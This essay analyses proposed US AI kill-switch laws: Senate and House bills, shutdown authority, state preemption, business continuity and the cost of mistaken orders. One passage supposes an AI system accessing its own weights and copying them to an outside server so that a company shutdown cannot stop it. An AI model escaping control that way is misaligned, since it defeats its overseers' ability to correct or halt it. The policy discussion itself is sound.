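Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, stopping the request without a vote on the bill's merits. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce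 an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported the day before Kennedy's request that senators expected none of the pending AI bills to move.

The House bill has gone a little further. PolicyRisk lists ten representatives, nine of them Democrats, who joined as cosponsors between 15 September and 5 October, but it lists no roll-call votes. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to introduce it again, and by then he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

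Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would fill part of the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce could halt or limit AI development at any company whose conduct poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could therefore act on an unreleased model, without waiting for an incident. The bill also leaves more to officials' judgement, because it is much easier to dispute whether a catastrophe is imminent than whether 10 people have died.

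In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Such oversight could help establish whether a company's switch works, but who may order its use is a separate question. How long state rules like this last may depend on Congress. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since proposed keeping state laws that give more protection, and Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum.

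### The dispute over government shutdowns

Lieu argues that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The June order is good evidence for this. Officials intervened anyway, using export law, which is meant to control who may receive a technology, and the result was broader than the order. The Kill Switch Act would improve the procedure by requiring officials to identify a defined incident, choose a proportionate response and report to Congress, and by allowing the company to appeal. However, the bill would not stop the Department of Commerce from using export law again.

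Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let cars go fast, and expects developers with good controls to release products sooner and win customers. If he is right, many companies will build switches even if no law requires them. A legal duty would matter most for a company that hopes to save money by leaving the switch out, or that has one but doesn't want to lose revenue by using it.

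The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut a system down. As they describe it, the question was about that ability, so the result doesn't show how many voters want DHS to be able to order a shutdown, which is the part critics object to most.

Some people doubt that a switch could work at all. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no actual red button exists and that powerful AI systems run across many computers. A company that hosts its model can overcome this by refusing all requests to the service. The objection is much stronger when a copy runs on somebody else's computers. The bill counts a system's unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as a loss of control. If the system then copied its weights to an outside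 server, an order to shut down the company's service would not stop that copy.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The delays in the Hugging Face case support his view. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems, so his objection applies mainly to government orders. Those orders are better suited to a slower emergency in which a company knows about the danger and refuses to act.

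Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and do no more. That could easily happen if DHS only checked that a company had the four required abilities. A rule based on results, such as one requiring companies to report how long their shutdown drills take, would make it less likely.

A shutdown can also harm people who have never heard of the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. When Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. The revenue threshold in the House bill would exempt most makers of such software from that requirement, but software that relies on a covered model stops working when that model is shut down.

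The House bill offers these users some protection. DHS must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and it may require companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup. But users would hear of an order only after DHS had issued it. That would be too late for a pharmacy to start looking for another way to check prescriptions, so it needs its own fallback whatever Congress decides.

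Thierer considers the law "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He offers no estimate for this, but some of the law's provisions justify concern. Under its definition, loss of control requires no deaths or damage, only that the system pursue a goal nobody intended. An agent that misunderstands a customer and cancels the wrong orders might qualify. The response would have to be proportionate, but DHS would be the first to judge whether it was, and its order would stay in force while the company asked for reconsideration. A company that took the full 48 hours to ask could wait until seven days after the order for a decision, and if DHS didn't answer by then, the request would count as refused. If a shutdown cost the company and its customers $10 million a day, a mistaken order would have cost them $70 million by then, and DHS would owe them nothing.

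An emergency order has to take effect before an appeal is over, or it would be useless against a fast-moving system. But the bill sets no end date for an order, so a mistaken one could last until DHS or a court lifted it. Congress could limit the damage by letting officials act at once but having each order expire after perhaps 72 hours unless DHS renewed it with fresh evidence, like the leases that keep a drone flying.
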